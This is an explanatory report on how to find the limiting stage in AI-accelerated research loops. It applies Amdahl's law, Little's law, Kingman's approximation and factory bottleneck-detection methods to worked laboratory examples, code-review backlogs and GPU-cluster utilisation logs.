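# Finding the bottleneck in AI-accelerated research: queues, compute use, review delays and rejected improvements

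## What it means for one stage to limit a research process

Companies that develop large AI models improve them by repeating a cycle called the research loop, in which researchers choose an idea, build it, test it, review the result, and adopt or reject it. Each stage can handle only so much work in a given time. AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster) now do a large part of the work in some stages and very little in others. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

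The bottleneck is the stage where a little more capacity would most increase the rate of useful adopted improvements. How much sooner AI agents lead to better models depends on this stage. If agents speed up a different one, the company may get much more code but hardly any more progress. The exact definitions come mostly from engineers, who have worked on the same problem in factories and computer systems for more than half a century.

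### One improvement on its way through the loop

In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It modelled the list on O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, but whose descriptions are too broad to show much about the work of an AI laboratory. Epoch AI drew its list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt.

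Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same data if it were trained on the hardest documents last. Someone first has to decide that the idea deserves people and computing power that other ideas also need. The researcher then designs a test, deciding what counts as a hard document, how large a model to try, and what result would count as a success. Building means writing the code that sorts the documents and preparing the dataset. During the run, a cluster trains small models with and without the new ordering, while one person watches for crashes and another maintains the hardware. The researcher then analyzes whether the gain is larger than chance variation and whether it is likely to hold in a bigger model. Finally, the researcher communicates the finding to the people who can act on it.

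Review and adoption should also be treated as separate stages, because work can wait at both. In review, a colleague or an AI reviewer checks the evidence and the code, which usually arrives as a pull request (a proposed change to shared code). In adoption, a team builds the change into the training of the next main model. OpenAI similarly describes its own research as a series of steps from designing an improvement to integrating it into a core training run, and notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

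In real projects, a failed run sends an idea back to design, and many ideas go no further than analysis. The stages also share people and machines. A researcher may write code on Monday and review a colleague's code on Tuesday, so an hour that an agent saves in one stage can be spent on another.

Researchers use agents unevenly across the six phases. When OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use by Epoch AI's categories, code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. OpenAI measured use in tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. Token counts are a poor guide to importance because a decision to drop a project may take only one paragraph. Epoch AI also rates automation from 0 to 5. At level 4, an AI system completes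 most of a task but a human still supervises and approves the output, so a highly automated stage can still go no faster than the person approving the work.

### The marginal test

Defining a bottleneck by its marginal effect goes back at least to *Bottlenecks in serial production lines* (Kuo, Lim and Meerkov, 1996), where the bottleneck is the machine whose production rate has the largest marginal effect on the performance of the whole line. The equivalent test for a research loop is to add 10% to the capacity of one stage, leave the others unchanged, and measure how much the rate of useful adopted improvements rises. If *A* is that rate and *c* is the capacity of a stage, the bottleneck is the stage with the largest value of (Δ*A*/*A*) ÷ (Δ*c*/*c*). A value of 1 means that 10% more capacity brings 10% more improvements, and a value of 0 means that it brings none. Because the measure uses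 percentages, a cluster can be compared with a team of reviewers. The measure leaves out cost, and a company might sensibly choose to relieve a lesser constraint because that is cheap.

The stage that limits a research process is the one that can complete the fewest candidates per day, which may not be the one that takes longest per candidate. In an imaginary laboratory, each candidate improvement needs 4 days of coding, 3 days of runs, 2 days of review and 1 day of deciding. The laboratory has four programmers, one cluster that runs one experiment at a time, two reviewers and one research lead. Mark Hill, in Computer Architecture Today, gives two rules for finding the maximum output of such a process: capacities in parallel add up, and the smallest capacity in a series sets the maximum for the whole. Together, the programmers can code one candidate a day and the reviewers can review one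 a day, while the lead can decide on one a day. The cluster can run only one every three days, so the laboratory can finish only one every three days. Adding a fifth programmer would not change this, even though coding takes longest. Production engineers call the bottleneck the slowest machine, and Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, specifies that "slowest" means having the lowest average production rate.

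It can also be a mistake to assume that the busiest resource is the bottleneck. Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2003), in *Comparison of Bottleneck Detection Methods for AGV Systems*, simulated a small factory in which three automated carriers took parts between three machines. The busiest machine was active 80% of the time and the carriers 66%. Cutting that machine's processing time by a third shortened the average interval between finished parts from 80.5 to 79.5 seconds, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Doubling the carriers' speed shortened it to 69.5 seconds. Per percentage point of time removed, speeding up the carriers shortened the interval about seven times as much as speeding up the machine. The carriers had long distances to cover and had to stop whenever the next station was occupied, and this waiting did not count as activity.

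*Shifting Production Bottlenecks* (Lawrence and Buss, 1994) uses another common definition, in which the bottleneck is the work centre with the longest queue. No bottleneck would have been found this way in the carrier simulation, because each machine had room for only one waiting part on either side and those places were nearly always empty. Roser and colleagues also point out that a few slow jobs can constrain a system more than many quick ones. For one reviewer, fifty pull requests at ten minutes each are about a day's work, while three safety evaluations at a week each are three weeks' work.

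Which stage is the bottleneck also depends on the outcome one wants to improve. Glasserman and Wang (1999), in *Fill-Rate Bottlenecks in Production-Inventory Networks*, modelled three stations that were busy 60%, 90% and 75% of the time, and measured the share of orders filled within a fixed delivery time. Adding enough capacity at the busiest station to lower its load by five percentage points raised that share from 93.0% to 93.8%. The same reduction in load at the least busy station, where processing times were erratic, raised it to 95.2%. The busiest station still limited total output. A company that wants an improvement ready before a large training run begins may therefore have a different bottleneck from one that wants as many improvements as possible over the year.

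A further complication is that research, unlike most factories, discards much of what it produces. The imaginary cluster tests ten candidates in thirty days. If the laboratory adopts one in ten, it gains one improvement a month. A second research lead who helped choose better candidates, and so raised the yield to one in five, would double that figure, as would a second cluster. Deciding could therefore be the bottleneck on the marginal test, which counts useful adopted improvements, even though the original lead had capacity to spare on a simple count of items per day.

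### Amdahl's law, and where it stops applying

The best-known piece of arithmetic about partial speed-ups comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against building machines out of many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions in typical production work went on managing data, and that part seemed to have to run in sequence. Even if designers cut it to a half or a third, it would cap the gain from parallel processing at five to seven times. The paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears Amdahl's name is

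speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

where *f* is the share of the original time that the faster part used to take, and *S* is the factor by which that part has sped up.

In the imaginary laboratory, a single candidate with no other work in its way takes ten days to complete the cycle. Four of those days are coding, so *f* is 0.4. If agents make coding ten times faster, those four days shrink to 0.4 and the cycle to 6.4 days, a speed-up of 1.56. If coding took no time, the cycle would still take six days, so the maximum speed-up is 1.67. The first tenfold gain saves 3.6 days, and all later advances in coding combined can save only the remaining 0.4.

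Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that the formula holds the amount of work fixed, while in practice people who get a faster machine give it a bigger problem. On a computer with 1,024 processors, three physics programs with sequential shares of 0.4% to 0.8% reached speed-ups above 1,000, where Amdahl's formula would have allowed roughly 110 to 200. By the same reasoning, the laboratory could keep its ten-day cycle and use the four coding days to write ten times as much code, which comes to 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 times the work. The objection matters for research, because people do attempt more when code is quicker to write. But the sequential part of Gustafson's programs stayed about the same size as the problems grew, whereas each extra experiment needs its own run and usually its own review. The laboratory gets close to 4.6 times the work only if the extra code makes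 a single experiment more informative without making it longer to run or harder to check.

Amdahl's law also concerns how long one task takes, whereas a company runs many projects at once and cares about how many it finishes. A change can speed up one project without increasing the number finished at all. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, explains that output depends on the total time across all stages when a system has few jobs. As the number of jobs grows large, the stage with the tightest limit determines output, and improving any other stage doesn't help. The results for the imaginary laboratory are as follows.

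| Change | Days for one candidate with no waiting | Candidates finished in 30 days at full load |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Coding ten times faster | 6.4 | 10 |
| A second, identical cluster | 10 | 20 |

Faster coding helps the lone project but not the busy laboratory, where the additional code just waits in the queue for the cluster. A second cluster helps the laboratory but not the lone project.

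*Bounds on Performance* describes an insurance company that nearly bought the wrong computers because it confused the total time per job with the time each job needs at the bottleneck. It planned to replace the computers at twenty sites with a model that it expected to be 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The new machine had a much quicker disk and a slightly slower processor, so the total time per job fell from 8.6 to 7.0 seconds. But the processor was the bottleneck, and the processor time per job rose from 4.6 to 5.1 seconds. Tests confirmed that the new machines would perform worse than the old ones with about fifteen or more terminals in use, and the company bought a different model.

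### Four signals

The marginal test is hard to carry out. Kuo and colleagues concede that nobody can measure the sensitivities in their definition while a production line is running, or calculate them efficiently beforehand. They instead use how often each machine is idle for lack of parts and how often it has to stop because the next machine cannot take its output. Anyone who studies an AI company similarly has to rely on indirect signs, which come from four main kinds of record.

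- Backlogs are the items waiting at a stage, and a growing one seems to show that the stage cannot keep up with the work it receives.
- Utilisation is the share of a stage's capacity in use, and a cluster or a team with nothing to spare seems to show that more of it would bring more results.
- Review latency is the time from submitting a change or result to the decision on it, and a lengthening wait seems to show that reviewers are holding up the loop.
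- Rejected and untried candidates seem to show, where some of them would have been real improvements, that the loop is losing progress already within reach.

Each of these describes the loop as it stands, whereas the marginal test concerns what would happen if somebody changed it. The carrier simulation shows how widely a description of the current loop can differ from the effect of changing it.

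### Why the limit moves, and why forecasters care

Relieving a bottleneck raises output only until the next constraint limits it. In the imaginary laboratory, a second cluster doubles output and a third brings it to one candidate a day. A fourth adds nothing, because by then the programmers, the reviewers and the lead are all fully occupied. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes such a shift within the company in *When AI builds itself*. Human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and employees now have far more ideas than they can pursue. The limit may already have moved again, since *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds that leading developers are rapidly passing review to AI systems. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and thinks compute may matter more as other limits ease.

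Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether some limit of this kind persists. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of researchers and policy experts who held sharply different pictures of the future. In what the report calls the Amdahl's law model, activities that AI cannot automate keep progress at a manageable pace. In the productivity-multiplier model, AI takes over an ever larger share of the work. Progress then either compounds, with each bottleneck removed soon after it appears, or fizzles because research yields too little for a given input. In the expanding pie model, progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance. People who expect rapid progress can treat today's bottleneck as a flaw that better tools will fix, while those who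 expect a plateau can treat today's automation as the easy part.

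## What queueing theory says about backlogs, waiting times and busy machines

Amdahl's law describes a single project that never waits for another. In a busy research organisation, most of the delay may come from waiting, and a backlog is the most visible sign of it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains when backlogs form and how fast they grow. It also explains why the longest queue can form at a stage whose capacity does not affect how many improvements are adopted.

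### Little's law

The basic relation is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of items in a system, *λ* is the average rate at which items arrive, and *W* is the average time an item spends there. If a review team receives 20 changes a day and has 60 open on average, a change spends an average of three days with the team. You can calculate any one of the quantities from the other two, which helps when one is hard to measure.

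*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof that *L* = *λW*. If *N* changes arrive during a month of length *T*, and *A* is the total time that changes spend open during that month, then the average number of open changes is *L* = *A*/*T*, and the average time per change is *W* = *A*/*N*. The arrival rate is *λ* = *N*/*T*, so *L* = *A*/*T* = (*N*/*T*) × (*A*/*N*) = *λW*. The law holds because each open change adds one to the queue while it accumulates waiting time.

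The law is exact for any finished period that begins and ends with nothing open. If some changes are open at either end, it still holds as long as those open at the start count as arrivals and only time spent open within the period is counted. Over an unlimited period, the arrival rate and the average time must each settle at a finite value. The law has few other conditions, so arrivals can bunch up at midday and stop at night, and the team can take the oldest change first, the newest first or any at random. It also applies to each class of items separately, so a company could use it for safety evaluations alone even if the same reviewers also handle ordinary code.

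Little's law describes what happened in a period, and Little notes that this is measurement rather than forecasting. Predicting how long changes would wait if agents submitted more of them also requires a model of how arrivals and reviews vary.

### Why waits grow so quickly near full capacity

The simplest model has one server, which in this case is the review team, working on one change at a time. Changes arrive at random, so that a new one is equally likely at any moment regardless of when the last one came. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If the team can handle *μ* changes a day, the mean time a change spends in the system is

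*W* = 1 ÷ (*μ* − *λ*)

Suppose the team can handle 25 changes a day. At 20 arrivals a day, the mean time from arrival to completion is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 days, and by Little's law four changes are open on average. At 24 arrivals a day, the mean time is one day, with 24 changes open. The 20% rise in arrivals makes the process take five times as long because the team's spare capacity shrinks from five changes a day to one. The team cannot save idle hours for the next rush. At 30 arrivals a day, there is no stable average, and the backlog grows by five a day for as long as arrivals continue at that rate.

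Treating a team as one fast reviewer is a fairly harmless simplification here. With five reviewers who can each handle five changes a day, the mean times would be about 0.31 days at 20 arrivals a day and 1.10 days at 24.

At 24 arrivals a day, the backlog is stable. People wait a day for an answer, but the team still decides all 24 changes. Hiring another reviewer would shorten the wait without increasing the number of changes decided per day. At 30 arrivals a day, the backlog grows because the team's capacity limits the number of decisions.

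Averages can also hide how bad an overload has become. Suppose the team starts with an empty queue, receives 30 changes a day for 20 days and always takes the oldest first. The backlog climbs to 100 and averages 50, so by Little's law the average time a change spends open within those 20 days is 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.7 days. The changes already decided also waited about 1.7 days on average. But a change submitted on the last day has 100 others ahead of it and will wait four days.

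### Kingman's approximation

Real work is often more uneven than the simple model assumes. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that allows for any pattern of arrivals and handling times at a single server:

mean wait ≈ [*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)] × [(*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²) ÷ 2] × *τ*

The result is the wait before work on an item begins. Adding the handling time gives the total time in the system. The three factors are as follows.

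- The first factor measures congestion. *ρ* is utilisation, the arrival rate divided by capacity. At 80% utilisation the factor is 4, at 96% it is 24, and at 99% it is 99.
- The second factor measures irregularity. *c*ₐ² is the variance of the gaps between arrivals divided by the square of the average gap, and *c*ₛ² is the same ratio for handling times. Each is 0 for a perfectly regular process and 1 in the simple model above.
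- The third, *τ*, is the average time needed to handle one item.

For the team with 20 arrivals a day, the formula gives a wait of 4 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.16 days. Adding 0.04 days for the review itself gives 0.2 days, as before. If agents submitted the same number of changes in bursts, so that *c*ₐ² was 4, the wait would rise from 0.16 to 0.4 days, although the reviewers had no more work. The approximation is most reliable when the server is close to full capacity. When arrivals are random, *c*ₐ² is 1 and the formula is exact and is called the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula.

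Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, used the exact formula to show how AI assistance can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In their example, a task done entirely by people takes one hour on average, with little variation (*c*ₛ² = 0.10). With AI assistance, a person spends half an hour checking a draft. In 15% of cases, an error escapes and returns later as rework averaging more than two hours. The mean time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but *c*ₛ² rises to 1.25.

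When an average of 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, the formula gives a mean wait of 0.55 hours for manual work and 0.71 hours for assisted work. Above about 0.76 tasks per hour, assisted work has the shorter wait. At 0.9 tasks per hour, the mean wait is 4.95 hours for manual work and 3.11 hours for assisted work, because the manual team is busy almost all the time. These figures come from chosen values, not from a real workplace, but they show that waiting time is a poor measure of capacity. The assisted team can handle about 18% more tasks per hour, even at arrival rates where its queue is longer.

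### A chain in which the longest queue is not the bottleneck

In another imaginary laboratory, agents produce 30 candidate improvements a day. The cluster can test 25 a day, and half of those pass. Reviewers can decide on 10 a day and, for simplicity, approve all of them. The last column of the table shows how many improvements are adopted if only one stage gets 25% more capacity.

| Stage | Arrivals per day | Capacity per day | Backlog growth per day | Adopted per day with 25% more capacity |
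|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, by agents | not applicable | 30 | not applicable | 10 |
| Testing, on the cluster | 30 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Review | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

After 20 days, 100 candidates are waiting for the cluster and 50 for the reviewers. Raising review capacity from 10 to 12.5 a day would increase adoption by 25%, even though review has the shorter queue. A manager who went by the longer queue would instead buy more computing power, which would not increase adoption. If the cluster could test 30 candidates a day, its backlog would stop growing, but 15 a day would then reach the reviewers, who would still decide on 10. The review backlog would grow by 5 a day instead of 2.5.

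A stage's backlog grows at the rate of its arrivals minus its capacity, but finding the bottleneck requires comparing the capacities of all the stages in the loop, in the same unit. Because only half of all candidates pass their tests, the agents have enough capacity for 15 adopted changes a day, the cluster for 12.5 and the reviewers for 10.

The calculation assumes that the candidates' quality stays the same. If the laboratory used extra cluster time to test each one more thoroughly, the reviewers might see ten better candidates a day, and more of the adopted changes would be useful.

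### Blocking, starvation and limits on work in progress

So far the queues have had unlimited room. In a factory, the space between two machines is limited, and when it fills up, the first machine has to stop. In *Bottlenecks in Production Lines with Rework*, Biller, Li and colleagues define the two ways a working machine can be forced to stand idle. It is starved if it has nothing to process, and blocked if the space after it is full and the next machine does not take a part.

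Suppose the imaginary laboratory allows at most 20 candidates to wait for the cluster and 20 for review. Once both queues are full, the reviewers still decide on 10 a day. Since half of the candidates tested pass, the cluster can test only 20 a day and is blocked for a fifth of the time. The agents can hand over only 20 of the 30 candidates they could produce each day, and are blocked for a third of the time. The queues are now equally long, so their lengths don't show where the bottleneck is, but it can be found from the idle time, because only the reviewers are never idle.

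Biller and colleagues describe a procedure for finding the bottleneck from idle time, which Kuo and colleagues had devised for simple production lines. It compares, for each pair of neighbouring machines, how often the first is blocked with how often the second is starved. An arrow goes from the first to the second if blocking is more frequent, and the other way if starvation is more frequent. A machine with no outgoing arrow is the bottleneck. If several machines have no outgoing arrow, the main bottleneck is the one with the largest differences between blocking and starvation around it. In the laboratory, the agents are blocked more often than the cluster is starved, and the cluster is blocked more often than the reviewers are starved, so both arrows point towards review and review is the bottleneck.

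Software projects can set similar limits. GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, now lets maintainers cap the number of pull requests a user may have open (*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, 2026). By Little's law, a cap also limits the wait. With 20 candidates waiting and 10 decisions a day, the average wait for review is two days, however many candidates the agents could produce. The laboratory loses no output as long as the reviewers always have something to review. If the cap is too low, they will run out of work on a day when most candidates fail their tests.

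Where long queues slow down the work itself, limiting them can raise output. Little describes a load test of a computer server that kept up with demand until it received about 18 requests a second. Beyond that, keeping track of the waiting requests took so much memory and processing time that the server slowed down, which made the queue longer. Code review may have a similar problem, because the longer a change waits, the more likely it is that someone alters the surrounding code and the author has to revise the change.

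### Rework and priorities

A change that a reviewer sends back will usually need another review. If one in five reviews ends this way, each change needs 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 reviews on average. A team that can do 25 reviews a day is then fully occupied by 20 new changes a day. Utilisation calculated from a log of new submissions alone would be 80%, even though the team has no spare capacity and its backlog would keep growing.

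Loch (1998), in *Operations Management and Reengineering*, includes the time spent on rework and on preparing equipment when calculating how much of a resource is in use. In Loch's example, a manufacturer of electrical connectors had to repeat prototyping in 75% of its development projects, so 100 projects would need at least 175 rounds of prototyping. *From Project to Process Management* also applies factory mathematics to product development, where the steps are uncertain, by treating engineers as workstations and projects as the jobs that move between them.

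Biller and colleagues found that a change in quality alone can move the bottleneck, even when every machine and storage space stays the same. In the imaginary laboratory, if the share of candidates that pass their tests fell from 50% to 30%, only 7.5 a day would reach the reviewers, who can handle 10, and the cluster would become the bottleneck. Rework can also make the order of the machines matter, whereas reversing an ordinary line without rework doesn't change its output. In one of Biller and colleagues' simulations, a ten-machine line with rework produced about 5% more when its more reliable machines were at the end than when the order was reversed.

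Giving some changes priority shifts the waiting onto the others. Suppose half of the 24 changes arriving each day at the original review team are urgent, and the reviewers always take the next urgent one first without interrupting a review. An urgent change then waits about 0.07 days, or 35 minutes of an eight-hour day, and a routine one about 1.85 days. The average wait is still 0.96 days, the same as without priorities. Loch describes this as concentrating congestion on background work. A company that tracks waiting times only for its most important experiments could wrongly conclude that it has no queue.

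Taking the shortest jobs first reduces the average wait, because short jobs no longer wait behind long ones. By Little's law, the number of jobs waiting also falls. But the team gains no capacity, and long jobs such as safety evaluations wait longest.

### Finding a bottleneck that moves

Breakdowns, bursts of work and absences can shift the bottleneck from hour to hour. *Shifting Bottleneck Detection* (Roser, Nakano and Tanaka, 2002) explains why queue length is a poor way to track the bottleneck. Some machines have no room for a queue, as in the carrier simulation. If the supply of parts exceeds capacity, every queue ahead of the bottleneck fills up. Machines may also process parts in batches of different sizes, and queues grow and shrink by chance.

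Their alternative, the active-period method, uses a record of what each machine was doing. A machine is active when it is working, under repair or changing tools, since others may have to wait for it. It is inactive when it is starved or blocked. At any moment, the bottleneck is the machine with the longest uninterrupted active period. When that period overlaps with the next bottleneck's, the method treats the bottleneck as shifting from one machine to the other.

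Roser and colleagues tried the method on a simulated line of four machines. The third machine took an average of 1.1 seconds per part, and the others took 1 second. Over 100,000 simulated seconds, the third machine was the bottleneck for 62% of the time, either alone or while the bottleneck was shifting between machines, and the first machine was for 33%. They counted 16,000 moves of the bottleneck with this method and 27,000 when they treated the machine with the longest queue as the bottleneck. A manager who kept moving workers to the longest queue would often have been reacting to random variation.

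The method did better than utilisation in a more complicated simulation with seven machines. The two busiest machines were active 94% and 89% of the time, which was too close to identify the bottleneck with confidence. Active periods showed that one was the bottleneck 82% of the time and the other 31%.

Even so, a long active period doesn't prove that more capacity would raise output. In the four-machine simulation, a new part arrived only every 1.25 seconds on average, so even the slowest machine could keep up. Speeding it up would have shortened the delays but not increased long-run output. Roser and colleagues acknowledge that the supply of parts could also be considered the bottleneck. The research equivalent would be a shortage of ideas worth testing.

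The method would also struggle with the imaginary laboratory in its original form, with unlimited queues. The agents, the cluster and the reviewers would all be active without a break, so whichever started first would have the longest active period. With limits on the queues, only the reviewers would work without interruption. The method would also be harder to apply to people, because a researcher with nothing to review will probably write code instead and will not look idle. *An algorithm for data-driven shifting bottleneck detection* reports tests of a similar procedure on records from two manufacturers. The procedure mainly requires the factory's software to monitor every state of every machine, and few research organisations are likely to record their staff's time in such detail.

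Many managers know about bottlenecks from Eliyahu Goldratt, who set out the ideas behind the theory of constraints in *The Goal*, a novel about a struggling factory. In Goldratt's procedure, a company first finds the constraint and gets as much as possible out of it as it stands. It then runs the other stages at whatever pace suits the constraint, and pays for more capacity only after that. Once the constraint has moved, the procedure starts again.

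In the imaginary laboratory, the first improvement might be an automatic check that stops incomplete changes from reaching a reviewer. The agents would then produce about 20 candidates a day instead of 30, which may look wasteful to anyone who judges a team by how much it uses its agents. Next, the laboratory would hire more reviewers, and once they could handle 12.5 candidates a day, the cluster would need attention too. This procedure suits a process with one constraint that stays the same long enough for someone to act on it. Roser and colleagues, who built on Goldratt's theory, found that the bottleneck moves in all but the simplest factories.

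### How queues mislead

A queue can be short because people have given up on joining it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One developer could have produced five pull requests a day but was held back by having to answer reviewers, restart builds and look after each request. If everyone in the imaginary laboratory responded like this, submissions might fall to the 10 a day that reviewers can handle. The review backlog would stop growing, but review would still be the bottleneck. Some open-source maintainers have restricted contributions themselves. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), one project stopped assigning tasks to contributors, and another blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years.

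Reviewers can also keep a queue short by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one draft delays all the others, so a busy reviewer sensibly skips the drafts that seem least risky. In one calculation, the reviewer's threshold for checking a draft rose from an 11% chance of error to 33% when risky drafts became more common. In a simpler calculation from *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% of the checking gets done (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5).

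There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said that since AI-assisted coding arrived, they had more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this had happened less often. These answers are recollections rather than measurements, but they suggest a company could approve more changes per day without adopting more real improvements.

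A long queue, however, may contain little of value. An agent can propose a hundred variations on an experiment for very little money, and most of them may not be worth the computing time. Newman and colleagues found that 38% of respondents saw unimportant or unnecessary pull requests more often than before, while 25% saw them less often, though the difference was only weakly significant. If the best candidates go to the front, the rest can wait indefinitely with little loss. The size of such a backlog mostly reflects how little it costs to generate proposals.

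Work can also wait where nobody records it. An idea may sit in someone's notes for months, and a finished change may stay on its author's computer because the author has reached the limit on open requests. Authors and agents also discard work before it reaches any queue. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an analysis of coding sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents produced made it into a saved version of the project. Work can also disappear after submission. In the study of unwanted AI pull requests on GitHub, maintainers or contributors deleted seven of the requests after the data was collected but before it was labelled. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that errors can also become extra work for customers or other teams, which makes the original process look more efficient than it is.

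### What to log at each stage

To avoid these mistakes, an organisation would need to follow each candidate from first proposal until well after adoption. The main things to record are listed below.

| Stage | Times to record | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | Proposal; decision to pursue or drop it | Who or what proposed it; its expected value at the time |
| Building | Start; completion; submission | Hours of human attention; agent cost; reason for any work left unsubmitted |
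| Testing | Ready to run; start and end of each run | Computing time; priority; crashes and repeats; result |
| Review | Submission; first look; each return; final decision | Minutes of attention; what the reviewer checked; reason for rejection |
| Adoption | Approval; integration into the main model or codebase | Measured benefit; later repairs or reversal |

Each candidate needs a permanent identifier, so that a second test or a later repair doesn't look like new work. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly recommend recording times, reviewers' effort, errors and links to rework for every task. They add that the variation in handling times is the hardest quantity to estimate, because it depends on rare failures that may take a long time to appear.

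The organisation also needs a record of when each team and machine was working, starved, blocked or unavailable. For people, the record should include what else they were doing. Otherwise, a reviewer who spent the afternoon writing code because no changes had arrived will look the same as one who wrote code to meet a deadline while twenty changes waited for review.

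## Records of how research computers are used

The scheduling software on a computing cluster automatically logs when each job arrived, when it started, which chips it held and how it ended. A log that shows jobs waiting while every chip is busy may be good evidence that compute is the bottleneck, but that depends first on what "busy" means, because engineers use the word "utilisation" for several different quantities.

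### Four meanings of utilisation

Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. There are four common measures of their use.

- The allocation rate is the share of chips that the scheduling software has assigned to jobs. A job usually keeps its chips until it ends, whether or not it uses them.
- Active time is the share of time during which a chip is running anything at all. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports this as "GPU utilisation".
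- Unit activity is the average share of a chip's separate compute units that are working.
- Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is useful arithmetic as a share of the chip's peak. FLOPs are floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication.

Active time can greatly overstate how much of a chip a job is using. Nvidia's A100 chip has 108 compute units, and Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) point out in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* that a job using just one of them can still show up as 100% utilisation.

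The formula for MFU is

MFU = *F* ÷ (*n* × *P* × *t*)

where *F* is the number of operations the model's training requires, *n* is the number of chips, *P* is the peak number of operations per second for one chip, and *t* is the time in seconds. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so *F* is 4.2 × 10²². The laboratory uses 256 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the run takes six days. At peak speed the chips could have done 1.31 × 10²³ operations in that time, so the MFU is 32%. If the same run took twelve days, the MFU would be 16% and the rental bill would double, but allocation and active time could be 100% in both cases. To estimate the cost of real training runs, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*,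 assume an MFU of 15% to 35% for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

A low MFU doesn't always mean waste. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, compared two fast H800 chips with six H20 chips that cost about the same in total. On mathematics tasks with long answers, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s, although their combined peak arithmetic speed was less than half as high. MFU also doesn't measure whether an experiment was worth running.

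A cluster can be full, do little arithmetic and still have a queue. Suppose 32 small experiments each hold two chips in a 64-chip cluster and run at an MFU of 10%. The allocation rate is 100%, so a job that needs 16 chips has to wait, even though the cluster is doing only as much arithmetic as six or seven chips would at peak speed. The waiting job could start if the cluster had more chips, or if each small experiment ran on one chip, provided it fits in the memory.

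*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a paper on Google's own AI chips, sorts these losses by who could fix them. Scheduling goodput is the share of time when all the chips a training job needs are available together. Runtime goodput falls when a job has its chips but loses time loading data or saving its progress. Program goodput measures how well the code uses the hardware.

### What cluster logs have found

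Three of the more detailed studies cover clusters at Microsoft, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Princeton University. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) uses logs that predate large language models, from a Microsoft model-training service called Philly. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers Acme, the Shanghai laboratory's data centre, when the laboratory was developing such models. Sheinberg and colleagues measured a cluster at Princeton.

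| Cluster and source | Sample | Utilisation | Waiting | Jobs that did not complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly, Jeon and colleagues | 96,260 jobs, October to December 2017 | Allocated chips active 52% of the time | In one large group, 25% of jobs on more than four chips waited at least ten minutes, against 10% of single-chip jobs | 17.2% unsuccessful, 13.5% stopped by users |
| Acme, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* | About 684,000 GPU jobs on 4,704 chips, March to August 2023 | Median active time 97% and 99% in its two clusters; median unit activity about 40% | Longest for small evaluation jobs | About 40% failed |
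| Princeton, Sheinberg and colleagues | 7,399 jobs on 319 chips, ten days in fall 2024 | Unit activity 29% across the cluster | Median of nearly two hours for one chip and two days for several | 34.2% ran out of time, 3.2% failed, 2.0% cancelled |

The percentages in the third column are hard to compare because they don't all measure the same thing. Philly's chips could report only active time, so its 52% is an upper limit on the share of compute units in use. Acme looks almost fully used on one measure and less than half used on another.

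Jobs often wait because the free chips are scattered across many servers. A large training job needs all its chips at once, preferably close together so that they can exchange data quickly. On Philly, when two thirds of the chips were in use, fewer than 4.5% of the servers were completely empty. Jeon and colleagues attribute about 80% of the waiting time of jobs on two or more chips to this fragmentation, and most of the rest to teams that had used up their quota. The scheduler could start a job sooner by spreading it over more servers, but the job then ran less efficiently. Chips in 16-chip jobs were active 44% of the time when the job occupied two servers and 29% when it occupied eight. Shortening the queue this way might therefore produce fewer results per week.

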